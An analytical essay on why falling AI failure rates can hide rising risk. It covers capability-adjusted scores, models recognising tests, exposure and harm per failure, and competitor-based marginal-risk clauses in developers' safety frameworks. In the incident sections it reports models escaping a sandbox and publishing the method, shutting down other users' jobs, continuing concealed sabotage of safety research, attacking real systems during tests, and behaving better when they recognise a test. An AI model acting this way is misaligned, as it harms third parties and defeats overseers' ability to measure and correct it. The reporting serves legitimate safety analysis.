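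Even a real fall in the failure rate doesn't determine the level of risk. In September 2026 an Anthropic system card reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, which put each model through about 4,100 simulated sessions. But the card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low previously. Incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain of its models' behaviour. Anthropic also said that some of the audit's scores depend heavily on which scenarios it includes, so they are "valuable primarily for comparing models".

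### Scoring safety relative to capability

One proposed cure is to subtract the part of a safety score that capability predicts. An evaluator plots many models' safety scores S against their capability scores C, fits a straight line through the points, and gives each model its distance from the line:

e = S − (a + bC)

Here a and b are the intercept and slope of the line, and e is the residual. A positive residual means a model is safer than is usual for its capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that future work make a related adjustment, so that general ability doesn't obscure what benchmarks have in common. Wang and colleagues used residuals of ranks and found that models with similar capability differed in safety by developer. This is useful evidence about how much credit developers deserve for their models' safety, although the study had only a few models from each developer.

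A model's residual is a poor guide to its absolute level of safety. Suppose S is the percentage of risky requests that a model handles safely, C is its capability score from 0 to 100, and the fitted line is S = 90 + 0.1C. The two newer models in the table are more capable, so people use them more and each failure does more damage.

| Model | C | Expected S | Actual S | Residual | Risky requests | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
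|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 1 million | $10 | $500,000 |
| New model on the line | 70 | 97 | 97 | 0 | 2 million | $15 | $900,000 |
| New model above the line | 70 | 97 | 97.5 | +0.5 | 2 million | $15 | $750,000 |

The model exactly on the line does 80% more harm than the old one, and the model that beats the line does 50% more. Harm per failure can grow because a more capable model can help with projects that an older one could not, such as the weapon designs Yu and colleagues mention when they compare GPT-5 with GPT-2.

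If safety scores fall as capability rises, as they did for sycophancy, a model can score above the line and still fail more often than a less capable model. With a line of S = 100 − 0.1C, the expected score is 95 at a capability of 50 and 93 at a capability of 70. A model at 70 that scores 94 has a residual of +1, but it fails on 6% of requests, while a typical model at 50 fails on 5%.

A buyer who relied on residuals could also choose the more dangerous of two products. A model with a capability of 90 and a safety score of 98.5 is half a point below the original line. Its failure rate is 1.5%, less than a third of the old model's 5%, yet the old model has the better residual. The adjustment removes the safety gain that comes with capability, even though users would benefit from it.

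### Refitting the line

Residuals also change when an evaluator refits the line to newer models. The table compares the model that scored 97.5 with the original line and with two possible lines a year later.

| Line | Expected S at a capability of 70 | Model's S | Residual | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: S = 90 + 0.1C | 97 | 97.5 | +0.5 | 2.5% |
| Newer models are safer: S = 94 + 0.06C | 98.2 | 97.5 | −0.7 | 2.5% |
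| Newer models are less safe: S = 88 + 0.1C | 95 | 97.5 | +2.5 | 2.5% |

An unchanged model can go from slightly better than expected to worse than expected, or to much better, when the fitted line changes. The residuals of all the models used in an ordinary least-squares fit also add up to zero. If every model's safety score fell by three points, the refitted line would drop by three points and every residual would stay the same.

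Wang and colleagues found that such a trend can weaken as more models are tested. When they expanded their set from 21 models to 40, the correlation between capability and good behaviour in the blackmail and leaking scenarios weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, though the uncertainty is large enough that chance could explain the change. Another of their measures tests whether a model recognises harmless behaviour as harmless. Its correlation with one capability test fell from 0.85 for the first nine models to 0.16 for 20.

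The choice of capability score also matters. *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for educational uses, reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability. Competition mathematics dominates its capability score, so two models can differ by about ten points almost entirely because of one contest. On the original line above, a ten-point difference in capability changes the expected safety score by one point, which is twice the margin by which the model beat the line. ELBench's correlation also comes from only nine models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.4, so the true correlation could be negative or positive.

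### Better models recognise more tests

More capable models are also better at recognising tests. If they behave more carefully during tests, their scores will improve by more than their behaviour in real use. Suppose two models each fail on 4% of the requests they don't recognise as tests and 1% of those they do. The older model recognises 20% of test requests, so its measured failure rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 4% = 3.4%. The newer one recognises 80%, so its measured rate is 1.6%, less than half the older model's. In real use both fail 4% of the time, provided they don't mistake real requests for tests.

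*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability by showing models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asking which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each family of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
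|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Anthropic's oldest entry was also from its smallest class of model, so size may account for some of that increase. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognize evaluations grew predictably with model size. It looked for signs of recognition inside the models instead of asking them.

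A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, or may not behave differently if it does. Li and colleagues didn't measure either, but they cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers strengthened or suppressed internal signals of test recognition. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases where the model privately treated a situation as a test and behaved well. In other cases, the model apparently recognised a test of whether it would refuse a request, and complied anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a safety score too low as well as too high.

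Test recognition complicates comparisons between releases, as developers' reports from 2026 show. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but also spoke of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes a similar finding from OpenAI in November. GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. The blogger expects tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores "indicate we are losing ground". That would follow if recognising a test improves a model's behaviour, but nobody has shown how large this effect is for these models. The trend also isn't universal, as Mythos 5.1 spoke of being tested about as often as its predecessors.

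*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Adjusting for capability wouldn't have solved this problem. If models recognise tests more often as they become more capable, the fitted line includes the resulting gain in scores, and a model that is unusually good at spotting tests for its capability gets a positive residual.

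Li and colleagues recommend that evaluators report, alongside the results, how easily models can recognise the test. Evaluators can also leave out cases where a model mentions being tested, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. However, this misses cases where a model recognises a test without saying so, as Anthropic found Mythos 5 sometimes did.

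## Fewer failures but greater harm per failure

Suppose a developer's tests are fair to both models, neither model detects that it is being tested, and the new model really fails half as often. Expected harm can still rise, because the failure rate p is only one of the three factors in R = N × p × h. The table compares a coding agent before and after an upgrade, where a failure is an unauthorised destructive action, such as deleting a customer's data.

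| | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per month (N) | 100,000 | 300,000 | × 3 |
| Failure rate (p) | 0.4% | 0.2% | × 0.5 |
| Harm per failure (h) | $1,000 | $2,000 | × 2 |
| Failures per month | 400 | 600 | × 1.5 |
| Expected harm per month | $400,000 | $1,200,000 | × 3 |
| Expected harm per task | $4 | $4 | × 1 |

The developer can truthfully announce that the failure rate fell by 50%, but its customers will see 50% more failures each month and three times the damage. To hold the damage at $400,000, the developer would have had to cut the failure rate by 83%, to about 0.067%.

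### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described a real release in similar terms in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, especially at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to selected partners, for defending important software. In the system card, Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends. Yet Anthropic also thought the model probably posed a greater risk from misalignment than any it had released before.

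Anthropic reconciles the two statements by comparing the model to a mountain guide. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in more danger, because clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs and follow that guide to more remote and dangerous places.

Anthropic gives three reasons why the same applies to Mythos Preview. A more capable model does more damage when it acts badly. It also solves problems in less intuitive ways, so an ordinary user is less likely to notice when something is wrong. Finally, because it usually works well, people give it wider permissions and watch it less. In the formula, p falls while N and h rise.

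Much of the added danger therefore comes from how people use the model. If Anthropic's staff had given Mythos Preview only the tasks and permissions they gave Opus 4.6, it might well have caused less harm, because it fails less often. The comparison with guides is also too favorable to AI, because climbers choose the harder route, while the people whose systems an AI agent damages may never have agreed to its use.

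*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, a commentary from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, counts the admission among the most important sentences in the system card. It also raises the possibility of unauthorised users getting access to the model and causing an accident, deliberately or not. A lower rate of misbehaviour with authorised users would do little to prevent such an accident.

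### What improved and what went wrong

Most of the before-and-after results in the system card favour the new model.

| Test | Mythos Preview compared with earlier models |
|---|---|
| Success of attempts to misuse the model | Less than half the rate of Opus 4.6, which was already very low |
| Deceptive behaviour | Less than half the rate of Opus 4.6 |
| Destructive actions in a simulated production system | 0.3%, the lowest of the models tested |
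| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Lower than all previous models |
| Continuing sabotage of safety research that is already under way | 7%, against 3% for Opus 4.6 |

The last result is a clear exception. Outside testers gave each model a record in which it seemed to have started compromising safety research, then let it continue. An earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%. When Mythos Preview did continue, its output was inconsistent with its own reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, which suggests concealment. Multiplying the rates gives apparent concealed sabotage in roughly 5% to 8% of trials for Mythos Preview and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. A model might never get into this situation in real use, because it would have to begin the sabotage itself. Anthropic considers the weakness fairly narrow, but an average over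 dozens of measures would hide it.

Anthropic's staff also saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, but it also posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Another time, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job, including those of other users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

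Nearly all of these incidents involved versions that Anthropic later improved, and it saw none of the most severe kind with the final model. Yet even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase in incidents mostly to the model's wider use and, to a lesser extent, to somewhat worse behaviour in the early versions. This is good evidence that fewer failures per task can go with more serious incidents overall. It doesn't show how much total harm changed, since that would require knowing how many tasks each model did and how much harm each incident caused.

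### How Anthropic rated the risk

Anthropic's separate risk assessment covers the narrower danger that a model misuses its access inside a powerful organisation in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic first estimates how likely the model is to attempt such an action, then how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. Better alignment makes attempts less likely, but greater skill at getting round restrictions makes them more likely to succeed. If attempts became half as common but five times as likely to succeed, successful attempts would be 2.5 times as common.

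Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had rated Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" in February, so the assessed risk rose but stayed very low. Anthropic attached no probability to either rating, so the increase could be anything from slight to several-fold. Both ratings are Anthropic's own judgements, though it had little commercial reason to say its newest model was its riskiest.

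Anthropic concluded that keeping its safeguards at the same standard would not be enough as models improved, and that it had to improve them faster. Under the formula, if exposure times harm per failure doubles with every release, the failure rate has to halve each time to keep risk constant, so after four releases it must be a sixteenth of what it was. A developer that cut its failure rate by 30% with each release would report better scores every time, but after four releases its risk would be almost four times as high.

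### What the behavioural audit measures

Many of Anthropic's alignment comparisons come from an automated behavioural audit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote about 1,150 scenarios, including attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work. One AI model, the investigator, plays the user, invents or supplies the tools, and can rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A second model, the judge, scores each conversation on several dozen measures, such as deception, flattery and reckless use of tools. Anthropic ran two investigations per scenario, 2,300 in all, and averaged the scores.

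Giving every model the same number of investigations makes the comparison fair, but it also removes exposure from the result. A model with a million users gets 2,300 sessions, the same as a model with a hundred users. The judge scores both the severity and the frequency of behaviour, so the audit captures some of h. But a simulated deletion does no real damage, and the judge can't observe what the same action would have done on a real company's servers.

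Anthropic names several weaknesses in the audit. The investigator struggles to simulate long sessions on networked computers, where the worst incidents occurred, so the audit gave no clear warning of how severe they could be. Rare behaviour takes very many sessions to find. Some scenarios continue real sessions in which Opus 4.6 or an early Mythos Preview had behaved badly, which could favour a model that misbehaves in other situations. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Anthropic also found internal signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested.

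Before letting staff use the model widely as an agent, Anthropic also held a 24-hour review with about a dozen kinds of quick checks. The review missed the most concerning behaviour too, and staff discovered it later by monitoring real use.

### Better scores and a worse rating

After Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model was not always its best-behaved one. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 had a similar alignment profile to Mythos Preview, and that the more capable Mythos 5 was slightly behind. Anthropic then reported that Opus 5 had the best audit result up to that point. The table shows these results beside the overall ratings for catastrophic risk from misalignment.

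| 2026 | Model or report | Result on alignment tests | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 | Later beaten by Mythos Preview | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Mythos Preview | Best to date | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June | Mythos 5 | Roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview | Very low |
| August | Risk report on all models in use by mid-July | No single result | Low |
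| September | Mythos 5.1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Low |

The summary of the system card originally gave the June risk rating as "low", and Anthropic corrected it to "very low" on June 25 to match the detailed assessment. The rating stayed at very low even though exposure had increased sharply. Anthropic had excluded outside use from its April assessment because so few customers had access. In June it released Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, to the general public. The June assessment added two ways the model could cause harm: undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments.

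The risk rating got worse between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the audit result improved. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the new rating in August, along with Anthropic's decision not to release a stronger internal model. Anthropic attributed the new rating to uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, and had not concluded that its models were behaving worse.

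Greater uncertainty can justify a higher estimate of expected harm. Suppose a company is 99% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, but sees a 1% chance that it has misunderstood its models and the true figure is 1 in 100. The expected probability is about 0.011%. If incidents reduce the company's confidence from 99% to 95%, the expected probability rises to 0.051%, almost five times as high, although its best guess is still 1 in 100,000. An audit that reports average scores would show no change.

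The new rating may also have a simpler explanation. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that most of the argument points to a very low risk, which Anthropic raised to low out of caution. But the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned, which is part of the total, was already rated low. The total can't be lower than one of its parts, so a rating of "very low" would have been inconsistent whatever the test results.

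### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

In the tests behind the new rating, Claude models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but they had access to the real internet and broke into real systems. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope, because the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic edited the record to make it more obvious that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked.

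A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Greg Casar refers to a review of 141,006 test runs and three incidents. That is a rate of about 0.002%, or one in 47,000. At that rate, an audit of 4,100 sessions, the number Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1, would have only an 8% chance of containing even one such incident. The rate looks excellent, but all three incidents were intrusions into systems whose owners had not agreed to any test. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth intrusion by early September.

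Even the rate is uncertain, because it depends on what the 141,006 runs were. One question in the letter is which models, period and types of test they cover. thezvi describes them as the occasions when a model had unintended internet access. If only a tenth of the runs had such access, the rate among runs where an intrusion was possible would be ten times as high, about one in 4,700.

Small percentages from everyday monitoring can mislead in the same way. In April, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview and its early versions tried to get round restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). At that rate, a company whose agents produced ten million completions a day could have up to 1,000 such attempts. Anthropic again put similar behaviour at under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1. Because both figures are upper limits, a reader can't tell whether the true rate rose or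 fell between April and September, and would also need the number of completions to know whether there were more attempts.

### Conversations about suicide on ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real traffic. It also gave some information about exposure, estimating that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

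Converting the 65% fall into a count requires knowing how common undesired responses were before the update. The table shows results for three hypothetical starting rates, assuming for simplicity that each of the 1.2 million people has one relevant conversation a week.

| Undesired responses before the update | People affected per week before | People affected per week after |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,000 | 4,200 |
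| 5% | 60,000 | 21,000 |
| 23% | 276,000 | 96,600 |

The 23% is the previous model's failure rate on OpenAI's set of difficult conversations, so it is probably too high for ordinary traffic. Depending on the previous model's failure rate there, the same 65% improvement could leave about 4,000 or almost 100,000 people a week with an undesired response.

The two published figures also measure different things, since one counts people with explicit signs of planning or intent and the other counts responses across a broader range of conversations. A person in crisis may send dozens of messages. OpenAI estimated separately that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the roughly 18 billion messages a week it counted in July 2025, that would be about nine million messages a week. Because such conversations are rare, a small detection error has a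 large effect. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, 400,000 of the 1.2 million people counted would be false alarms.

Harm is even harder to calculate. OpenAI counts a response as undesired if it breaks the company's guidelines, which could include both failing to mention a crisis line and encouraging someone to die. The published figures don't show how many people were harmed, how many would have been harmed without ChatGPT, or how many it helped.

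The 65% drop in the failure rate was probably large enough to reduce the total number of undesired responses, at least for a while. If the share of sensitive conversations stayed the same, use would have to grow almost threefold before the total returned to its old level. ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled between February and October 2025, and another doubling would still leave 30% fewer undesired responses than before the update.

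### When harm per use is the better measure

A developer could object that counting total harm penalises a product for being useful. People use a product more because it helps them, so benefits grow along with harm. Suppose each task by the coding agent at the start of this section is worth $50 to a customer. The old agent produced $5 million of benefit and $400,000 of harm a month, and the new one produces $15 million of benefit and $1.2 million of harm. The net benefit has tripled, from $4.6 million to $13.8 million, but somebody who looked only at total harm would reject the upgrade.

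Harm per task is the right measure for a customer deciding whether to give the agent one more task. But harm per task is p × h, and the published score contains only p. In the example, the failure rate halved while harm per task stayed at $4, so a customer who relied on the score would think each task was half as risky as before. The objection justifies leaving out N but not h.

Greater use of an AI system can also reduce total harm if it replaces something worse. If human engineers previously did the additional 200,000 tasks and caused an average of $6 of damage on each, the old total was $400,000 from the agent plus $1.2 million from the engineers. After the upgrade, the total is $1.2 million, a fall of a quarter, even though the agent causes three times as much damage as before. The effect of ChatGPT also depends on what it replaces, since some people who discuss suicide with it would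 otherwise have called a crisis line and others would have talked to nobody.

Total harm matters more when the people who bear it don't share the benefits, or when nobody can repair the damage. If each task has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a catastrophe, running 100,000 tasks a month gives about an 11% chance of one within a year. At 300,000 tasks a month, the chance is about 30%. The risk per task is the same in both cases, and each customer could reasonably consider it negligible.

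When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it judged that the model's promise, especially for cyber defence, justified risks that seemed manageable. But it urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. If they followed that advice, harm per failure would fall without any change in the model's alignment scores.

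## Marginal risk measured against competitors' models

A developer can admit that its model might help somebody build a weapon and still argue that releasing it changes little, because people can already get the same help elsewhere. This is an argument about marginal risk, so its meaning depends on the baseline. If "elsewhere" means a library and a search engine, the developer is claiming that its model isn't very dangerous. If it means a competitor's model, the developer is claiming only that a similar model is already available, and its own model may still be very dangerous.

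The idea of marginal risk spread in AI policy during a debate about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Developers can't withdraw these models once people have downloaded them, but much of the information the models provide is also in textbooks and on the web, so the debate centred on how much danger they added. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and others, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, among the works that brought the concept into AI. The nuclear and transport industries already used it.

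Chen and colleagues subtract the old system's risk from the new one's, which works when the new system replaces the old. But a new model usually joins its competitors on the market, so its marginal risk is the difference between total risk with it and total risk without it. If a competitor's model causes $10 million of harm a year and the new one causes $9 million, subtraction shows a $1 million improvement. Total harm falls by that amount only if every user of the old model switches, and it rises to $19 million if nobody does.

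### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) separate two baselines that developers often don't clearly distinguish. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

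Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year with 2023 technology, and five developers in turn each release a model slightly more useful to attackers than the last.

| Latest release | Chance of an attack per year | Increase over the best earlier model | Increase over 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | | |
| Developer A | 1.3% | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| Developer B | 1.6% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
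| Developer C | 1.9% | 0.3 points | 0.9 points |
| Developer D | 2.2% | 0.3 points | 1.2 points |
| Developer E | 2.5% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |

Under a rule that no model may add more than 0.5 points, all five models would pass on a post-AI baseline, although together they more than double the risk. Only developer A's model would pass on a pre-AI baseline. A post-AI baseline also gives developers an incentive to split a large increase in risk across several releases. A developer whose next model would add 1.2 points could release three intermediate versions first, so that each of the four releases adds only 0.3.

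A pre-AI baseline can still miss risk that adds up across models, because each model is scored separately. Suppose instead that the five models are equally capable and that each adds 0.3 points through its own accidents. Each is then 0.3 points above the 2023 level and passes on either baseline, but together they add 1.5 points. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk before it becomes unacceptable.

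### Six companies' policies in 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, the policies that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. The table gives the wording at that time.

| Company | What its framework provided |
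|---|---|
| Anthropic | If another developer passes a danger threshold without equivalent measures, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| OpenAI | If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly" its own |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels may change if a model is not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models" with weaker security |
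| Meta | A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Assessments consider "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Thresholds concern help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |

These provisions apply at different stages. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed themselves to weaken protections on a model they had already recognised as dangerous. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon used the comparison earlier, to decide whether a model was dangerous at all. Amazon belongs on the list only loosely, because its one example of an existing tool was internet search rather than a competitor's model.

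The provisions were also fairly new. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a race to the bottom, and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, in consultation with governments. Anthropic added the broader clause in October 2024. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind removed its February statement that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

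OpenAI introduced its clause in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas before it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". To use the clause, OpenAI must judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

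OpenAI's framework requires it to rigorously confirm only that the competitor has acted. OpenAI merely has to "assess" the effect on risk, which is much harder to determine. The first condition is therefore weaker than one published summary suggests. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) says that OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the change would not meaningfully increase risk. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were the six companies in the table.

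### Fixed baselines for capability

Anthropic and OpenAI also use fixed baselines, but for a different decision. OpenAI rates a model's biological and chemical capability as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they would get from unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Measuring this help requires trials with a comparison group. For AI that improves AI, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 baseline.

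Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline, which the Frontier Model Forum described in 2025 as the fixed starting point for assessing a model's risk before safeguards. The baseline now appears in a footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in February, did not include this footnote. Anthropic probably added it when it rewrote the threshold in May.

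OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, while Anthropic's includes the best models of 2023, such as GPT-4. Anthropic's baseline therefore already includes some of the help that OpenAI would count as added by AI.

With a fixed baseline, a competitor's release can't make a model look less dangerous. A model that OpenAI would rate High stays High even if ten rivals have matched it. But the rating matters mainly because it determines the safeguards, and OpenAI's competitor clause allows the company to change those safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI's safety advisers also consider what other developers have deployed, and with what protections, when they judge whether safeguards are sufficient.

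### What changed in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). The competitor clause was an exception to that promise, and Anthropic dropped both in version 3. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

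The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. Anthropic may still rely on marginal risk, but under conditions that the old clause lacked. If it concludes that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must publish:

- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
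- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of continuing
- its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation

When the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a risk report, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. This improves on a bare comparison because readers learn the level of risk as well as how much the model adds to it.

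Comparison with competitors can also make the policy's requirements stricter. If Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. These commitments apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it expects that it often won't have enough information. To proceed on grounds of marginal risk, Anthropic has to report only "what we know". Poor information about competitors therefore makes the commitments to delay less likely to apply, but doesn't block the argument for proceeding. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

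GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the change a mixed review. GovAI values the new risk reports and thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but it worries that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

OpenAI's position is less settled. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company needed a broader approach than its existing Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks after the announcement, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to give Astra its first Critical rating for cybersecurity. The new rules described in November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) require safety cases (evidence-based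 arguments that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves to each new stage. There is no sign that OpenAI has withdrawn the competitor clause or publicly invoked it.

OpenAI's actions since the summer suggest that it is not relying on the clause. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. The newer model was less honest about its actions and more willing to exceed its instructions. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the decision left Anthropic in a strong position. OpenAI compared the model with its own earlier one, and a competitor's lead did not change the outcome.

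### Do stricter safeguards still help?

The companies argue that safeguards cost money, delay releases and sometimes block legitimate researchers. In their view, if a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, an attacker whom one company turns away can use that model instead, so the stricter company accepts these drawbacks without making the world safer. OpenAI wrote that such a competitor would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk", and Anthropic wrote that its own contribution to the risk would be small.

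Williams and colleagues say this would be true of deliberate misuse only if attackers knew about the less protected model and could easily switch to it. They question both conditions. Information about dangerous capabilities may not be public, and although switching is probably easy in most cases, running an open-weight model can take hardware and skill that a chatbot's user doesn't need.

The first two conditions depend on the share s of would-be attackers who would use the competitor's model. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack and would all use the strict company's model if they could. Its safeguards stop all of them, and the competitor's stop nobody, so 100s people get help. If the strict company removes its safeguards, all 100 get help, a proportional increase of (1 − s)/s.

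| Share who would switch | Number helped if safeguards stay | Number helped if safeguards go | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | None |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 11% |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 100% |
| 20% | 20 | 100 | 400% |

The argument is nearly right if nine in ten attackers would switch to a competitor's model, but badly wrong if only one in five would. The actual share is an empirical question, and probably differs between a skilled state programme and a lone amateur who knows only the most famous chatbot. The amateur's case is important because many of the frameworks' thresholds concern help for novices.

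The remaining condition is that attackers gain nothing from using two models together, which Williams and colleagues think is unlikely. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 50% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, and the other model's rates are reversed. Either model alone completes the attack 5% of the time, but an attacker who uses the better model for each step succeeds 25% of the time. Both companies could truthfully report that their models were equally dangerous, yet each would be wrong to conclude that removing its safeguards added no risk.

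A company that wants to use its clause must also judge whether the other model has crossed the danger threshold, whether that model's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. Developers struggle with the first judgement even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. The second judgement is harder because companies keep some safeguards confidential. If a company had an 80% chance of being right on each point, and the errors were independent, it would be right on all three only 51% of the time. The errors may well be biased, too, because a company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

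The argument is strongest for misuse when the competing model is a well-known open-weight model that is free, easy to run and just as capable. Its developer can't add safeguards later, so attackers will keep their access. A competitor can tighten the safeguards on an online service within days. If it does so after OpenAI has relaxed its own, OpenAI has to strengthen its safeguards again, because its clause requires it to stay more protective than the competitor. Until OpenAI notices the change and responds, its model may be the easier one to misuse.

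### Accidents and loss of control

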